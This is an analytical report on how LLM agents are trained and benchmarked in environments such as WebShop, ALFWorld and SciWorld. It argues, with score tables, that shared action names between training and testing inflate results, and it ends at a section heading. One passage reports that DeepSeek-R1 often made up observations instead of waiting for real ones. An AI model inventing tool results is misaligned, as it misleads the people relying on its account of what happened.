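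In one BabyAI task, the agent has to pick up a green box three steps ahead and one to the left. The environment lists `pickup green box 1` as an available action, but the earlier agent keeps writing `move forward` until it runs out of turns. The later agent immediately uses the pickup command, which works from a distance. It improved here largely by learning what that command can do, which would probably be of little use in a grid world without it. BabyAI's reward also falls with each step, so part of the higher average comes from shorter episodes.

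### Why the comparison with commercial models is weak

AgentEvol beat GPT-4-Turbo in four environments and lost in seven. Its widest lead was in WebShop, where it scored 76.5% and GPT-4-Turbo scored 15.5%. Even DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a very small coding model, reached 67.5% there after the same training. Both trained models scored higher than the expert human shoppers in the original WebShop study, who reached 59.6%, but AgentGym's requests are easier to match to the page because they state the colour and size in a fixed form.

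The ACL version's results for newer models show more clearly what the test measures. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, solved every Wordle task and 88% of the mazes, but only 5% of the WebShop tasks and 8% of the household tasks. Xi and colleagues report that it often ignored the ReAct format and made up observations instead of waiting for the real ones. An agent trained on thousands of correctly formatted trajectories has a clear advantage over such a model, even if it is worse at reasoning. Untrained models' low WebShop scores therefore do not establish that the trained agents are better shoppers in general.

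AgentLM, the older family trained on a different set of agent trajectories, also has very uneven results. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0 in ALFWorld and 36.5 in WebShop, but 4.0 in TextCraft and 0.5 in BabyAI, so what it learned from those trajectories evidently did not transfer to every environment. Xi and colleagues attribute the weak results of such models in some environments to gaps in their training data.

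### Tests on unfamiliar tasks and tools

The ACL version adds a test outside the training data, with unseen tasks in ALFWorld and BabyAI and two environments the agents had never encountered, Academia and Sheet.

| Test | Untrained Llama-2-Chat-7B | AgentLM-7B | AgentTraj | AgentTraj-L | AgentEvol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, unseen tasks | 0.0 | 57.7 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 67.5 |
| BabyAI, unseen tasks | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
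| Academia | 0.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| Sheet | 0.0 | 14.3 | 24.3 | 25.2 | 26.2 |

Xi and colleagues conclude that AgentEvol generalises strongly. The ALFWorld scores support this for new tasks in a known environment with known commands, but the BabyAI scores are evidence against it. On BabyAI, the agent scored 82.7 on AgentEval but 6.2 on unseen tasks, where self-improvement brought no gain over imitation alone. The unseen tasks may be harder, and a GPT-4-Turbo score on them would have helped to show whether they are.

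Academia and Sheet are the only new environments in the test. The untrained model scored zero in both, so training did help there. This is reasonable evidence that trajectory training transfers something to new tools, although the other tools in AgentGym come from the same earlier benchmark, AgentBoard, so the style of task was not entirely new. Each environment has only 20 tasks, and AgentEvol beat imitation in Academia by one task, so the results are very weak evidence that self-improvement transfers more than imitation does.

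### AgentGym-RL: training without demonstrations

In the original project, standard reinforcement learning worked poorly. Training in several environments at once was unstable, so Xi and colleagues trained agents in one at a time. Even then, the agents scored below those trained with AgentEvol in WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, and training them took about 15 times the resources.

In a follow-up, *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained newer models, Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, without demonstrations. The five training environments were WebArena, TextCraft, BabyAI, SciWorld and a "deep search" environment, in which the agent answers factual questions with a search engine.

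Their main algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The agent attempts the same task several times, usually eight, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The agent can therefore learn from a task that no expert has solved, as long as its attempts differ in reward.

The number of turns allowed during training strongly affected the results. With a limit of ten in the deep search environment, rewards rose quickly and then collapsed as the agent fell into repetitive actions. With a limit of five, training was stable but levelled off. The proposed solution, ScalingInter-RL, starts with a low limit and raises it in stages, so that the agent learns short solutions before it attempts long ones. Only the turn limit changes, and the objective is still the expected reward.

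A later version of *AgentGym-RL*, submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, specifies that the limit rises from 8 to 12 to 15 turns in WebArena and from 5 to 8 to 10 in deep search. The exact numbers seem to matter little, since seven variants of the deep search schedule produced scores between 36.8% and 39.1%.

| Environment | Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | Fixed turn limit | Staged turn limit | OpenAI o3 |
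|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 |
| Deep search | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 49.5 |
| TextCraft | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| BabyAI | 66.7 | 92.2 | 96.7 | 94.4 |
| SciWorld | 1.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 27.7 | 57.5 | 61.8 | 62.5 |

Reinforcement learning brought a 7-billion-parameter model's average score close to that of OpenAI's o3, a much stronger general model. Most of the gain came from the training itself, and raising the turn limit in stages added about four points. The agent trained with the staged limit beat the comparison agent in all five environments, though its lead in any one of them could be chance. In deep search, the comparison agent trained with at most five turns but had ten in the test, so the staged agent also had more practice with episodes as long as those in the test.

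Some of the more detailed results are based on very few tasks. The WebArena test has 50 tasks, but the untrained model's score of 9.76% matches 4 successes out of 41, which suggests that the score leaves out nine tasks. Xi and colleagues praise the staged agent's "unique robustness" on the hardest TextCraft items, but its 33% score there appears to be one success out of three items.

The gains are also uneven within an environment. In SciWorld, the staged agent rose from 0% to 88.6% on tasks that involve finding things but stayed at 0% on mixing chemicals. Xi and colleagues describe the mixing tasks as impossible for every model they tested, but o3 and the untrained Llama-3.1-70B each score 40% on them in the paper's own table.

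All five scores come from the environments in which the agents trained, and the later version specifies the ReAct format for both training and testing. The agents relied less on demonstrations than AgentEvol's, but they had practised with the test's commands throughout. Xi and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 preprint that their agents perform well "within in-domain settings" and leave new environments and unfamiliar tools to future work. In the later version, they argue that the variety of environments forces successful agents to develop general reasoning, but benchmark scores from the training environments cannot test that claim.

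## How the training interface comes to match the test interface

AgentGym uses one prompt template for demonstrations and tests by design. Other projects end up doing the same with less planning. A benchmark already has working environments, prompts and a scoring rule, so researchers who need recordings of successful agents usually have a strong model attempt the benchmark's tasks and save the results.

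### Recording the training data

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, set the pattern. Several of them had also built AgentBench, and they drew on six of its eight environments, all except the card game and the puzzles. They call their data AgentInstruct and the models they trained on it AgentLM. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect instructions. Four environments have training tasks of their own. For the operating system and the database, the researchers adapted public questions or had GPT-4 write new ones.
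2. Have a teacher model, mostly GPT-4, attempt the tasks in AgentBench's test set-up, with a task description, one worked example and alternating thoughts and actions.
3. Keep only the attempts that earn the full reward, or at least two thirds of it in web browsing. The 35,341 instructions yielded 1,866 trajectories, including 351 purchases from 1,485 WebShop requests.
4. Train a student model, Llama 2 Chat, to predict what the teacher wrote. AgentInstruct makes up 20% of the mixture, and ordinary conversations with OpenAI's models make up the rest.
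5. Test the student on new tasks in the same six environments, and on six other tasks.

The WebShop prompt for the test offers `search[keywords]` and `click[value]`, as AgentBench's does. The filter in step 3 also strengthens the match, because an attempt full of malformed commands rarely earns the full reward. The recordings that remain therefore show fluent use of the interface as well as good decisions.

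Gu and colleagues cite AgentTuning, AgentGym and two other projects as cases where the test interface closely matches the training interface. In each case, the student model trains on the same environment description, actions and action names that the test uses.

### What the training loss counts

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. Song, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBank*, a larger project of the same kind, write it as:

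L = − Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁ … tⱼ₋₁) × 1[tⱼ ∈ Y]

Here tⱼ is the j-th token of the recording, and Y contains the tokens of the teacher's thoughts and actions. The last factor is 1 for tokens in Y and 0 for the instructions and observations. The student therefore receives the whole recording as input but is trained to predict only the teacher's tokens.

Take the action `click[B000VOHH8I]` from the perfume purchase, and treat `click[` and the product code as one token each. (A real model splits the code into several.) Two imaginary students have each learned half of the action:

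| Student | Probability of `click[` | Probability of the right code | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers another verb but knows the bottle | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.41 |
| Knows the verb but prefers another bottle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.41 |

The loss is the same for both students, but if a small program translated the verb, the first would usually open the right product and the second the wrong one.

The string `click[` is also much more common than any product code, and it begins three of the four actions in the perfume episode. A model is likely to learn it early, and once the model predicts it with near certainty, the string adds almost nothing to the loss. Further training then mostly affects harder choices, such as which product to open, so learning the interface doesn't stop a model from learning to shop.

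However, training on the recordings does not reward the model for reading the list of actions. Every WebShop prompt offers the same two actions, so a model that ignores the list and writes `click[` from memory has the same loss as one that looks up the name each time.

An agent can get better at finishing tasks even as its loss gets worse. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes training for up to 50 passes over recordings from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, which AgentGym calls SciWorld. Success often kept rising after the loss on unseen recordings, which measures how well the agent predicts the expert's exact text, had started to get worse.

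### Four kinds of overlap

Training and testing can overlap in four ways:

| What they share | Example in WebShop | Do new test requests remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | the same perfume request appears in both | yes |
| Task distribution | requests in both follow the same template | no |
| Interface | both prompts offer `search[...]` and `click[...]` | no |
| Dynamics | in both, clicking a product code opens that product's page | no |

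The interface and the dynamics often change together. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) tests agents separately on new tasks in a known environment and on new environments. The new environments differ in background knowledge, observations and actions at the same time.

Researchers usually check whether test tasks also appear in the training data, which they call contamination. Zeng and colleagues searched their training data for ten-token sequences from the test tasks, allowing small differences, and called a task "dirty" if more than 80% of its tokens matched. They found seven dirty tasks out of 1,021, six of them among the 50 household tasks. For example, one test task was to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, and a training task was to heat a mug and put it there.

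These near-copies cannot explain the household results. The 7-billion-parameter AgentLM solved 42 of the 50 tasks. Even if it solved all six of the tasks that had near-copies from memory, it still solved 36 of the other 44, or 82%.

In WebShop, only one request was classed as dirty, but 47% of the tokens matched, largely because the requests share phrases about price limits. Song and colleagues found overlaps of about nine words in 41% of their WebShop test requests and also attribute them to the template. Such figures mostly reflect a shared task distribution. Neither check covers shared action names, which appear in both the training and test sets by design.

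In another experiment, Song and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 300 WebShop recordings. Its average reward rose from about 16 to 73.3 on those 300 requests and from about 16 to 62.8 on the official test set. Holding out tasks therefore removed an advantage of roughly ten points from having seen the exact requests. It left a gain of about 47 points, part of which may still come from familiarity with the interface.

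Familiarity with a simulated shop's interface helps an agent with every request in that shop, including requests nobody has written yet. Deleting leaked test tasks from the training data solves contamination but doesn't remove this advantage. Randomly splitting tasks into training and test sets doesn't remove it either, because the split guarantees that both sets use the same interface. To remove the overlap, researchers have to change the interface in either training or testing.

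### AgentLM in familiar and unfamiliar environments

Zeng and colleagues tested AgentLM, which is Llama 2 after further training, on the six environments in its training data and on six held-out tasks. Each pair of scores below lists Llama 2 first and AgentLM second. The overall scores are weighted averages in the style of AgentBench, calculated separately for each group of tasks.

| Task | 7B, before → after | 13B, before → after | 70B, before → after | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
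|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Held-in** | | | | | |
| ALFWorld | 2.0 → 84.0 | 2.0 → 76.0 | 6.0 → 86.0 | 14.0 | 78.0 |
| WebShop | 4.4 → 63.6 | 7.2 → 70.8 | 1.5 → 64.9 | 67.2 | 58.6 |
| Mind2Web | 3.7 → 6.4 | 2.3 → 8.4 | 0.2 → 13.5 | 15.7 | 22.6 |
| Knowledge graph | 0.0 → 18.1 | 0.0 → 26.8 | 0.0 → 47.0 | 27.2 | 52.1 |
| Operating system | 8.3 → 17.4 | 9.0 → 18.1 | 9.0 → 21.5 | 32.6 | 36.8 |
| Database | 0.3 → 30.6 | 1.3 → 33.7 | 9.3 → 37.7 | 15.0 | 33.7 |
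| Overall | 0.19 → 1.96 | 0.20 → 2.11 | 0.27 → 2.55 | 1.59 | 2.75 |
| **Held-out** | | | | | |
| ScienceWorld | 5.9 → 13.7 | 6.4 → 18.0 | 7.9 → 20.8 | 21.2 | 36.4 |
| MiniWoB++ (small web tasks) | 0.0 → 28.9 | 19.6 → 31.1 | 0.7 → 60.7 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| WebArena | 1.23 → 0.74 | 1.11 → 1.60 | 0.62 → 3.81 | 4.56 | 6.28 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 22.6 → 22.3 | 25.2 → 29.6 | 37.5 → 41.6 | 37.4 | 52.1 |
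| ReWOO (planning without observations) | 48.3 → 50.9 | 48.7 → 55.7 | 55.1 → 66.0 | 71.0 | 79.7 |
| Card game | 0.0 → 7.0 | 0.0 → 2.5 | 5.0 → 23.5 | 24.5 | 50.0 |
| Overall | 0.38 → 0.67 | 0.49 → 0.78 | 0.51 → 1.40 | 1.49 | 2.13 |

Training raised the 7B model's overall score tenfold in familiar environments and by 76% on the held-out tasks. The 70B model's held-out score nearly tripled, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to larger models generalising better.

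They also trained models on only the conversations or only the trajectories. The results change the picture considerably:

| Model and test | Untrained | Conversations only | Trajectories only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, held-in | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.34 | 1.96 |
| 7B, held-out | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 13B, held-in | 0.20 | 0.43 | 1.57 | 2.11 |
| 13B, held-out | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
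| 70B, held-in | 0.27 | 0.99 | 2.47 | 2.55 |
| 70B, held-out | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.40 |

At 7B and 13B, training on conversations alone produced almost the whole held-out gain. Training on agent trajectories alone made the 7B model seven times better in familiar environments but four times worse on the held-out tasks. A large gain in environments that match the training data can therefore come with a loss on other tasks. Only the 70B model improved much more on held-out tasks when trajectories were added to the conversations, and the evidence for transfer there is fairly good.

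Zeng and colleagues also examined failed attempts in three of the familiar environments. Llama 2 often repeated itself or chose invalid actions, and in one knowledge graph task it responded to an error by telling the user to implement the missing function. AgentLM made far fewer such mistakes. Zeng and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 already had the ability to act as an agent and that training activated it without overfitting. But learning an interface would also reduce invalid actions in the environments that use it, so this analysis cannot rule out overfitting.

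### AgentBank: more data and more tasks

AgentBank has 51,287 trajectories from 16 datasets. Filtering discards the tasks that GPT-4 fails, which leaves an easier training set. To avoid this, Song and colleagues showed GPT-4 the correct answer to some failed tasks and had it try again. For others, they converted existing solutions into agent actions or used a program to search for a correct sequence. GPT-3.5 then wrote most of the thoughts to explain the known actions.

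Their models, called Samoyed, improved on both kinds of test. The 7B version rose from 6.2 to 41.6 on nine held-in tasks and from 5.5 to 29.5 on five held-out ones. But some of the held-out tests have close relatives in the training data:

| Held-out test | Related training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Samoyed-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle (questions) | three question sets with a search tool | 4.0 | 32.0 |
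| TheoremQA (mathematics) | MATH, with Python and Wikipedia tools | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| IC-Bash (command line) | IC-SQL, from the same benchmark | 7.0 | 59.2 |
| MiniWoB++ (web tasks) | three other web datasets | 0.4 | 24.2 |
| ScienceWorld | three household datasets | 7.8 | 14.2 |

TheoremQA also gives the agent Python and Wikipedia, so the agent answers new questions with tools it knows from training. The largest gain came on the command-line test, which closely resembles a task in the training data. Familiar tools did not always bring large gains, however, as the mathematics gain was modest. Song and colleagues credit AgentBank's unified interaction format for much of the transfer between skills.

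Samoyed-7B's SQL training transferred very little to AgentBench's database tasks. Its score on IC-SQL, which supplied 4,540 training trajectories, rose from 4.0 to 59.2. On the AgentBench tasks, which also require SQL but use a different set-up, it scored 9.7, compared with 8.0 for Llama 2. The interface may not fully explain this gap, because the tasks and scoring also differ.

Samoyed's overall AgentBench score was 1.60, compared with 0.34 for Llama 2. Under AgentBench's weights, 72% of that increase comes from household tasks, web shopping and web browsing, the three environments that AgentBank covers. Most of the rest comes from the heavily weighted puzzles, where Samoyed scored only 8.2.

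Two further experiments show losses that a matched test can miss. When Song and colleagues removed the thoughts from the training data, Samoyed-7B's held-in score barely changed, from 41.6 to 41.2, but its held-out score fell from 29.5 to 22.8. When they removed the general conversations, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options, fell from 47.7 to 23.1, slightly below the score expected from guessing. They attribute this drop to overfitting to the ReAct style, so the model may have lost more of its ability to answer in another format than of its knowledge.

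### Pipelines of 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs no teacher, but the agent still trains and is tested with the same prompt. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) reports success rates of 90.8% in ALFWorld and 72.8% in WebShop for its larger model, after training in those environments. Its set-up has become a convention. For example, *GAGPO* (2026) uses the same training and evaluation settings, changing only the method under study, and reuses the earlier paper's published scores for prompted models.

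The ALFWorld prompt describes the model as "an expert agent operating in the ALFRED embodied environment" and lists the actions currently allowed. Nearly the same text appears in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (February 2026), *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) and *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (October 2026). Training every agent with nearly the same prompt makes the training methods easier to compare. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports results on held-out tasks, but these tasks come from the same two environments used in training.

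In *Agent Data Protocol*, Song, Ramaneti and colleagues (2025) made matching the test interface an explicit goal of supervised training. They translated 13 existing datasets, including AgentInstruct, into a common format. They then converted the data into the format of each test harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, because they consider this step necessary for effective training.

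| Pipeline | Trained on | New in the test | Same interface? | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, AgentTuning | 1,866 trajectories from six AgentBench environments | other tasks in those six; six further tasks | yes for the first group; other commands for the second | Llama 2 Chat, usually with worked examples |
| Song and colleagues, AgentBank | 51,287 trajectories from 16 datasets | other tasks from nine of them; five further datasets | yes for the first group; partly for the second | Llama 2 Chat with one worked example |
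| Xi and colleagues, AgentGym | 6,130 trajectories from 11 environments | other tasks in those 11; two further environments | yes for the first group; mainly the ReAct layout for the second | Llama 2 Chat, at 2% or less in all 11 |
| Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, Agent Data Protocol | samples from 13 datasets with 1.3 million trajectories | tasks from four benchmarks | yes, through conversion | untrained Qwen2.5 models in the same harness |
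| *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* | easier task groups in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld | new tasks, including harder groups and unseen task types | yes | four untrained models, at 0.8% to 29.9% in ALFWorld |
| *Learning from All-Failed Groups* | the agent's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop | other tasks in the same two environments | yes | untrained Qwen2.5 models with various prompts |

Some of these tests also share environment dynamics with the training data. Song, Ramaneti and colleagues used data that includes 4,200 recordings of agents exploring the sites in WebArena, one of their four benchmarks.

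A shared interface matters less if people use it outside the benchmark. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) converts 78,000 trajectories into one format, in which each turn contains reasoning and a single shell command. The turn format is specific to the project, but the shell commands work on any similar computer.

### An uneven comparison

An untrained model must learn the interface from the prompt, which often contains only a short description and one worked example. AgentBank has 5,315 WebShop recordings, averaging 3.4 turns each, so three passes through them give a model about 54,000 shopping actions to learn from. Reinforcement fine-tuning involves practice on a similar scale. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes 250 updates with 128 attempts each, or 32,000 attempts.

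The choice of interface can therefore affect the baseline much more than the trained score. Song, Ramaneti and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with two harnesses:

| Harness | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 2.2% | 40.3% | 38.1 |
| OpenHands | 10.6% | 36.8% | 26.2 |

The trained scores differ by less than four points, but the untrained model scored almost five times as high with OpenHands as with SWE-agent. The measured gain from training is therefore 12 points larger with SWE-agent than with OpenHands.

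Their results on AgentBench's operating-system tasks show a similar effect of model size. The 14B model rose from 2.8% to 20.8%, a gain of 18 points, while the 32B model gained only 6.9 points because it started at 27.8%. The large gap between the starting scores of two models from the same family suggests that the smaller one had trouble with the format, although the larger model's greater skill could also contribute. Song, Xiong and colleagues likewise found smaller gains for Mistral and Llama 3 than for the weaker Llama 2.

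Even for one model in one environment, the baseline varies between papers. AgentTuning reports an average WebShop reward of 4.4 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, AgentBench reports 11.6, and AgentBank reports 15.8. After training on AgentInstruct or AgentBank, the model scores in the low sixties, so the reported gain could be from about 45 to 59 points, depending on the baseline.

The trained score can still be correct, and a company that runs one shop with fixed commands may care only about how well an agent performs in that shop.

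### Shared standards for testing and training

Newer software makes it easier to use one environment for both training and testing. In March 2026, Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues proposed a common standard for agent benchmarks in *CUBE*. They counted more than 300 benchmarks and expected the number to double by the end of the year. Researchers often have to write new code to connect to each one.

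The CUBE standard lets a benchmark's developers wrap it once, so that any compatible platform can use it for evaluation, reinforcement learning or recording training data. CUBE combines the Model Context Protocol with Gym, an established interface for reinforcement learning. The Model Context Protocol provides `tools/list`, which returns the available tools, and `tools/call`, which uses one. Gym provides the pattern for resetting a task, taking a step and returning a reward.

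Lacoste and colleagues compare CUBE with several other platforms:

| Platform | Main purpose | Coverage in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CUBE | a common wrapper for testing, training and data collection | 9 benchmarks |
| NeMo Gym (NVIDIA) | large-scale reinforcement learning | more than 40 environments |
| OpenEnv (Meta and Hugging Face) | creating and sharing training environments | more than 30 environments |
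| Harbor | testing and reinforcement learning in isolated containers | more than 46 adapted benchmarks |
| AgentBeats | testing, with other agents as judges | more than 250 benchmarks |

BrowserGym unifies web benchmarks. HAL, a leaderboard from Princeton, tracks cost as well as accuracy. Exgentic uses adaptors to connect existing agents to existing benchmarks without changing either.

These platforms could make better tests much easier to run. A researcher could train an agent in a few environments and test it in dozens of others. CUBE also has a setting, `tool_config`, that replaces a benchmark's tools without changes to its code, so a researcher could train an agent with one set of tools and test it with another. Song, Ramaneti and colleagues needed an average of 77 lines of code to convert training data from their common format for a new harness, which would make it practical to train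 on several formats at once.

The same convenience makes matched training the easiest option. Harbor can generate reinforcement-learning data from established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, and OpenEnv offers WebArena as a training environment. CUBE requires each benchmark to come with default tools, and many users will probably keep them for both training and testing. CUBE's proposed registry lists each benchmark's licence, hardware needs and number of tasks, but has no field to show which tasks are reserved for testing.

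CUBE can also pass on "privileged information", such as correct answers or the code that grades a task. Lacoste and colleagues intend this information for automated judges and for training methods in which a teacher model knows more than the student. If developers use it to train on tasks that later appear in a test, the test has ordinary contamination as well as an interface shared with training.

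## Renaming the actions while leaving the tasks unchanged

In February 2026, Gu and colleagues introduced PIPE, a method for testing how trained agents perform on familiar tasks when the actions have new names. They applied it to 16 environments, six from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym. The paper was later a spotlight at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### Two sets of new names

PIPE leaves the environments unchanged, because a small program called a wrapper translates between the new action names and the original ones. Each environment has two renamed versions, one that uses synonyms and one that uses meaningless symbols.

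| Environment | Original | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (AgentGym) | `search`, `click` | `find`, `press` | `z1`, `z2` |
| WebShop (AgentBench) | `search`, `click` | `query`, `select` | `z1`, `z2` |
| ALFWorld (AgentGym) | 13 commands, such as `go to` and `take` | `navigate to`, `grab` | `z1`, `z2` |
| ALFWorld (AgentBench) | the labels `THOUGHT` and `ACTION` | `THINK`, `MOVE` | `z1`, `z2` |
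| SciWorld | 26 commands, such as `pour` and `mix` | `decant`, `blend` | `z19`, `z21` |
| Knowledge graph | seven tools, such as `get_relations` | `list_relations` | `z1` |
| Wordle | the label `Action:` | `Guess:` | `Z` |

Several reviewers independently checked each synonym to make sure it expressed the same intention and did not change the task's difficulty. The wrapper rejects the original names. An agent that writes `click` in the synonym version of the shop gets an error telling it to use `press`. Without this rule, an agent could ignore the new names and score as well as before.

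Under this rule, an agent that chooses the right bottle but writes `click` gets no credit for the choice. A lower score therefore shows that the agent failed to adopt the new names, but the agent may still know how to shop.

The rewritten version of AgentGym's household task renames the commands themselves, while AgentBench's renames only the labels in front of the thought and the action, so commands such as `go to cabinet 2` stay the same. Some synonyms are also looser than others, and `MOVE` is an odd substitute for `ACTION` in a game where the agent mostly walks around a house.

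Replacing a name everywhere can also damage the surrounding text. In the symbol version of TextCraft, the crafting game, the agent has "recipes to z3 items in Minecraft" and can "z1 an object" from "the z2". The descriptions are otherwise unchanged, and a careful reader can work out what the symbols mean, but the prompt is harder to understand than if only the commands had changed. Any model, trained or not, should therefore perform somewhat worse on the symbol versions.

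### The models

The trained agents tested in six AgentBench environments are released models from two families, AgentLM and Agent-FLAN. AgentLM's training recordings come from the same six environments.

For AgentGym, Gu and colleagues trained four open models, so each model can be compared before and after training. These are Google's Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion. Each model went once through a dataset with as many recordings per environment as AgentTraj-L, AgentGym's larger set of demonstrations. For further comparison, the researchers also tested three of OpenAI's GPT models, which they had not trained.

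### Scores under the new names

AgentLM-13B, the middle model of its family, had the largest drop. Its score on AgentBench's version of WebShop fell from 61.2 to 4.4 when the actions were renamed with synonyms, and to 3.1 with symbols. The test has 200 shopping tasks, so chance cannot explain a drop this large.

The models trained on AgentGym's recordings did much better in the same shop but had serious trouble in SciWorld, the simulated science laboratory:

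| Model | WebShop: original | Synonyms | Symbols | SciWorld: original | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.9 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 62.4 | 75.3 | 68.0 |
| Gemma3-4B, untrained | 28.3 | 11.6 | 16.1 | 48.3 | 41.9 | 41.7 |
| Gemma3-12B, untrained | 16.0 | 15.6 | 10.9 | 38.7 | 35.8 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 | 51.2 | 50.3 |
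| Gemma3-4B, trained | 85.8 | 50.6 | 75.0 | 82.2 | 53.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemma3-12B, trained | 86.5 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 84.7 | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 | 81.2 | 65.5 | 54.5 |

(The WebShop figures must be average rewards, although the paper lists success rate as the measure, because a success rate over 200 tasks would always be a multiple of 0.5.)

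In WebShop, the trained Qwen3-8B lost six points when the commands were replaced with synonyms and less than two when they were replaced with symbols. It still scored far above its untrained version, so most of its gain from training did not depend on the words `search` and `click`. In SciWorld, the same model lost 19 points with synonyms and 27 with symbols. The trained Qwen3-14B scored only about four points above its untrained version with symbols.

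SciWorld provides better evidence than WebShop that training causes this sensitivity, because most untrained models scored so low in WebShop that their scores could not fall much. In SciWorld, the four untrained models scored between 39 and 60. Averaged over the two rewrites, they lost only four to seven points before training, but 21 to 31 points after it.

However, untrained models' scores are not always stable when actions are renamed. GPT-5-mini lost 15 points on WebShop under either rewrite, about two thirds of its score. Three of the four trained models lost less. WebShop's commands have been public since 2022 and OpenAI does not publish its training data, so GPT-5-mini may have seen them before. But the untrained Gemma3-4B lost almost as much, and GPT-5-mini scored higher in SciWorld under both rewrites than with the original names. Some words suit a model better than others. *Action-Space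 Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that models differ greatly in how they respond to different presentations of the same actions.

The next table therefore compares each model with its own untrained version. It gives the average change in score under the two rewrites, first for the untrained model and then for the trained one, in seven of the ten AgentGym environments. In the BIRD environment, the agent writes database queries.

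| Environment | Test tasks | Gemma3-4B | Gemma3-12B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 200 | −6.6 → −30.2 | −5.9 → −30.8 | −7.0 → −22.9 | −3.8 → −21.2 |
| WebShop | 200 | −14.5 → −23.0 | −2.8 → −9.2 | +3.2 → −3.8 | −0.1 → −6.0 |
| BIRD | 200 | −8.3 → +1.8 | −4.3 → −0.5 | −7.5 → −1.5 | +1.8 → +0.5 |
| TextCraft | 100 | −8.5 → −8.5 | −2.5 → −6.0 | −8.5 → −4.5 | −0.5 → −4.0 |
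| Wordle | 25 | −4.0 → +8.0 | −8.0 → −2.0 | +4.0 → −12.0 | −2.0 → −6.0 |
| Movie | 20 | +25.0 → −25.0 | +2.5 → −2.5 | −10.0 → +5.0 | −2.5 → −10.0 |
| Weather | 20 | +2.5 → −5.0 | +5.0 → −10.0 | −2.5 → +2.5 | −15.0 → −10.0 |

After training, all four models were more sensitive to renaming in SciWorld and WebShop. The other five environments show no clear pattern. Across their 20 comparisons, training made results under renaming worse in ten and better in nine, with one tie. In BIRD, three of the four models performed better with the new name after training than before.

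Many of these smaller differences could be due to chance, especially in Movie and Weather, which have only 20 tasks each. For example, the trained Gemma3-4B's drop from 60% to 25% in Movie with symbols is a difference of only seven tasks. The drops in SciWorld are much more reliable because they come from 200 tasks and appear in all four models.

Gu and colleagues claim less in the final version of the paper than in the preprint. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that trajectory fine-tuning "substantially amplifies interface shortcutting" and that models without it "remain largely stable". In the ICML abstract, they wrote that such training "can amplify" reliance on the original interface, that agents trained this way degrade sharply "in several environments", and that other agents are "often more stable". The revised wording fits the scores better, because the preprint's wording is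 hard to reconcile with GPT-5-mini's result in WebShop and with the five environments where training made no consistent difference.

### When training lowers the original score

Training on the recordings sometimes lowered scores, even when the actions kept their original names. In Wordle, Qwen3-14B solved all 25 puzzles before training and eight after. Qwen3-8B dropped from 22 puzzles to five, and Gemma3-12B from 11 to two. Training also lowered scores in Maze, and in Movie it lowered Gemma3-12B's score from 85% to 15%.

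The losses in Wordle and Maze may come from the thoughts in the demonstrations for those games, which GPT-4-Turbo added to moves already known to be correct. A model that imitates these thoughts learns to justify a guess briefly, which may replace the longer reasoning it would otherwise use to narrow down the possible words. Modern models such as Qwen3 already reason well before agent training, so they have more reasoning ability to lose than Llama 2 did.

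These losses make a small change under renaming harder to interpret. When Gu and colleagues renamed the film tool, the trained Gemma3-12B lost only 2.5 points on average. But it scored just 15 points before the renaming, so the small loss is almost no evidence of how well it had learned what the tool does.

### Calls to names that no longer exist

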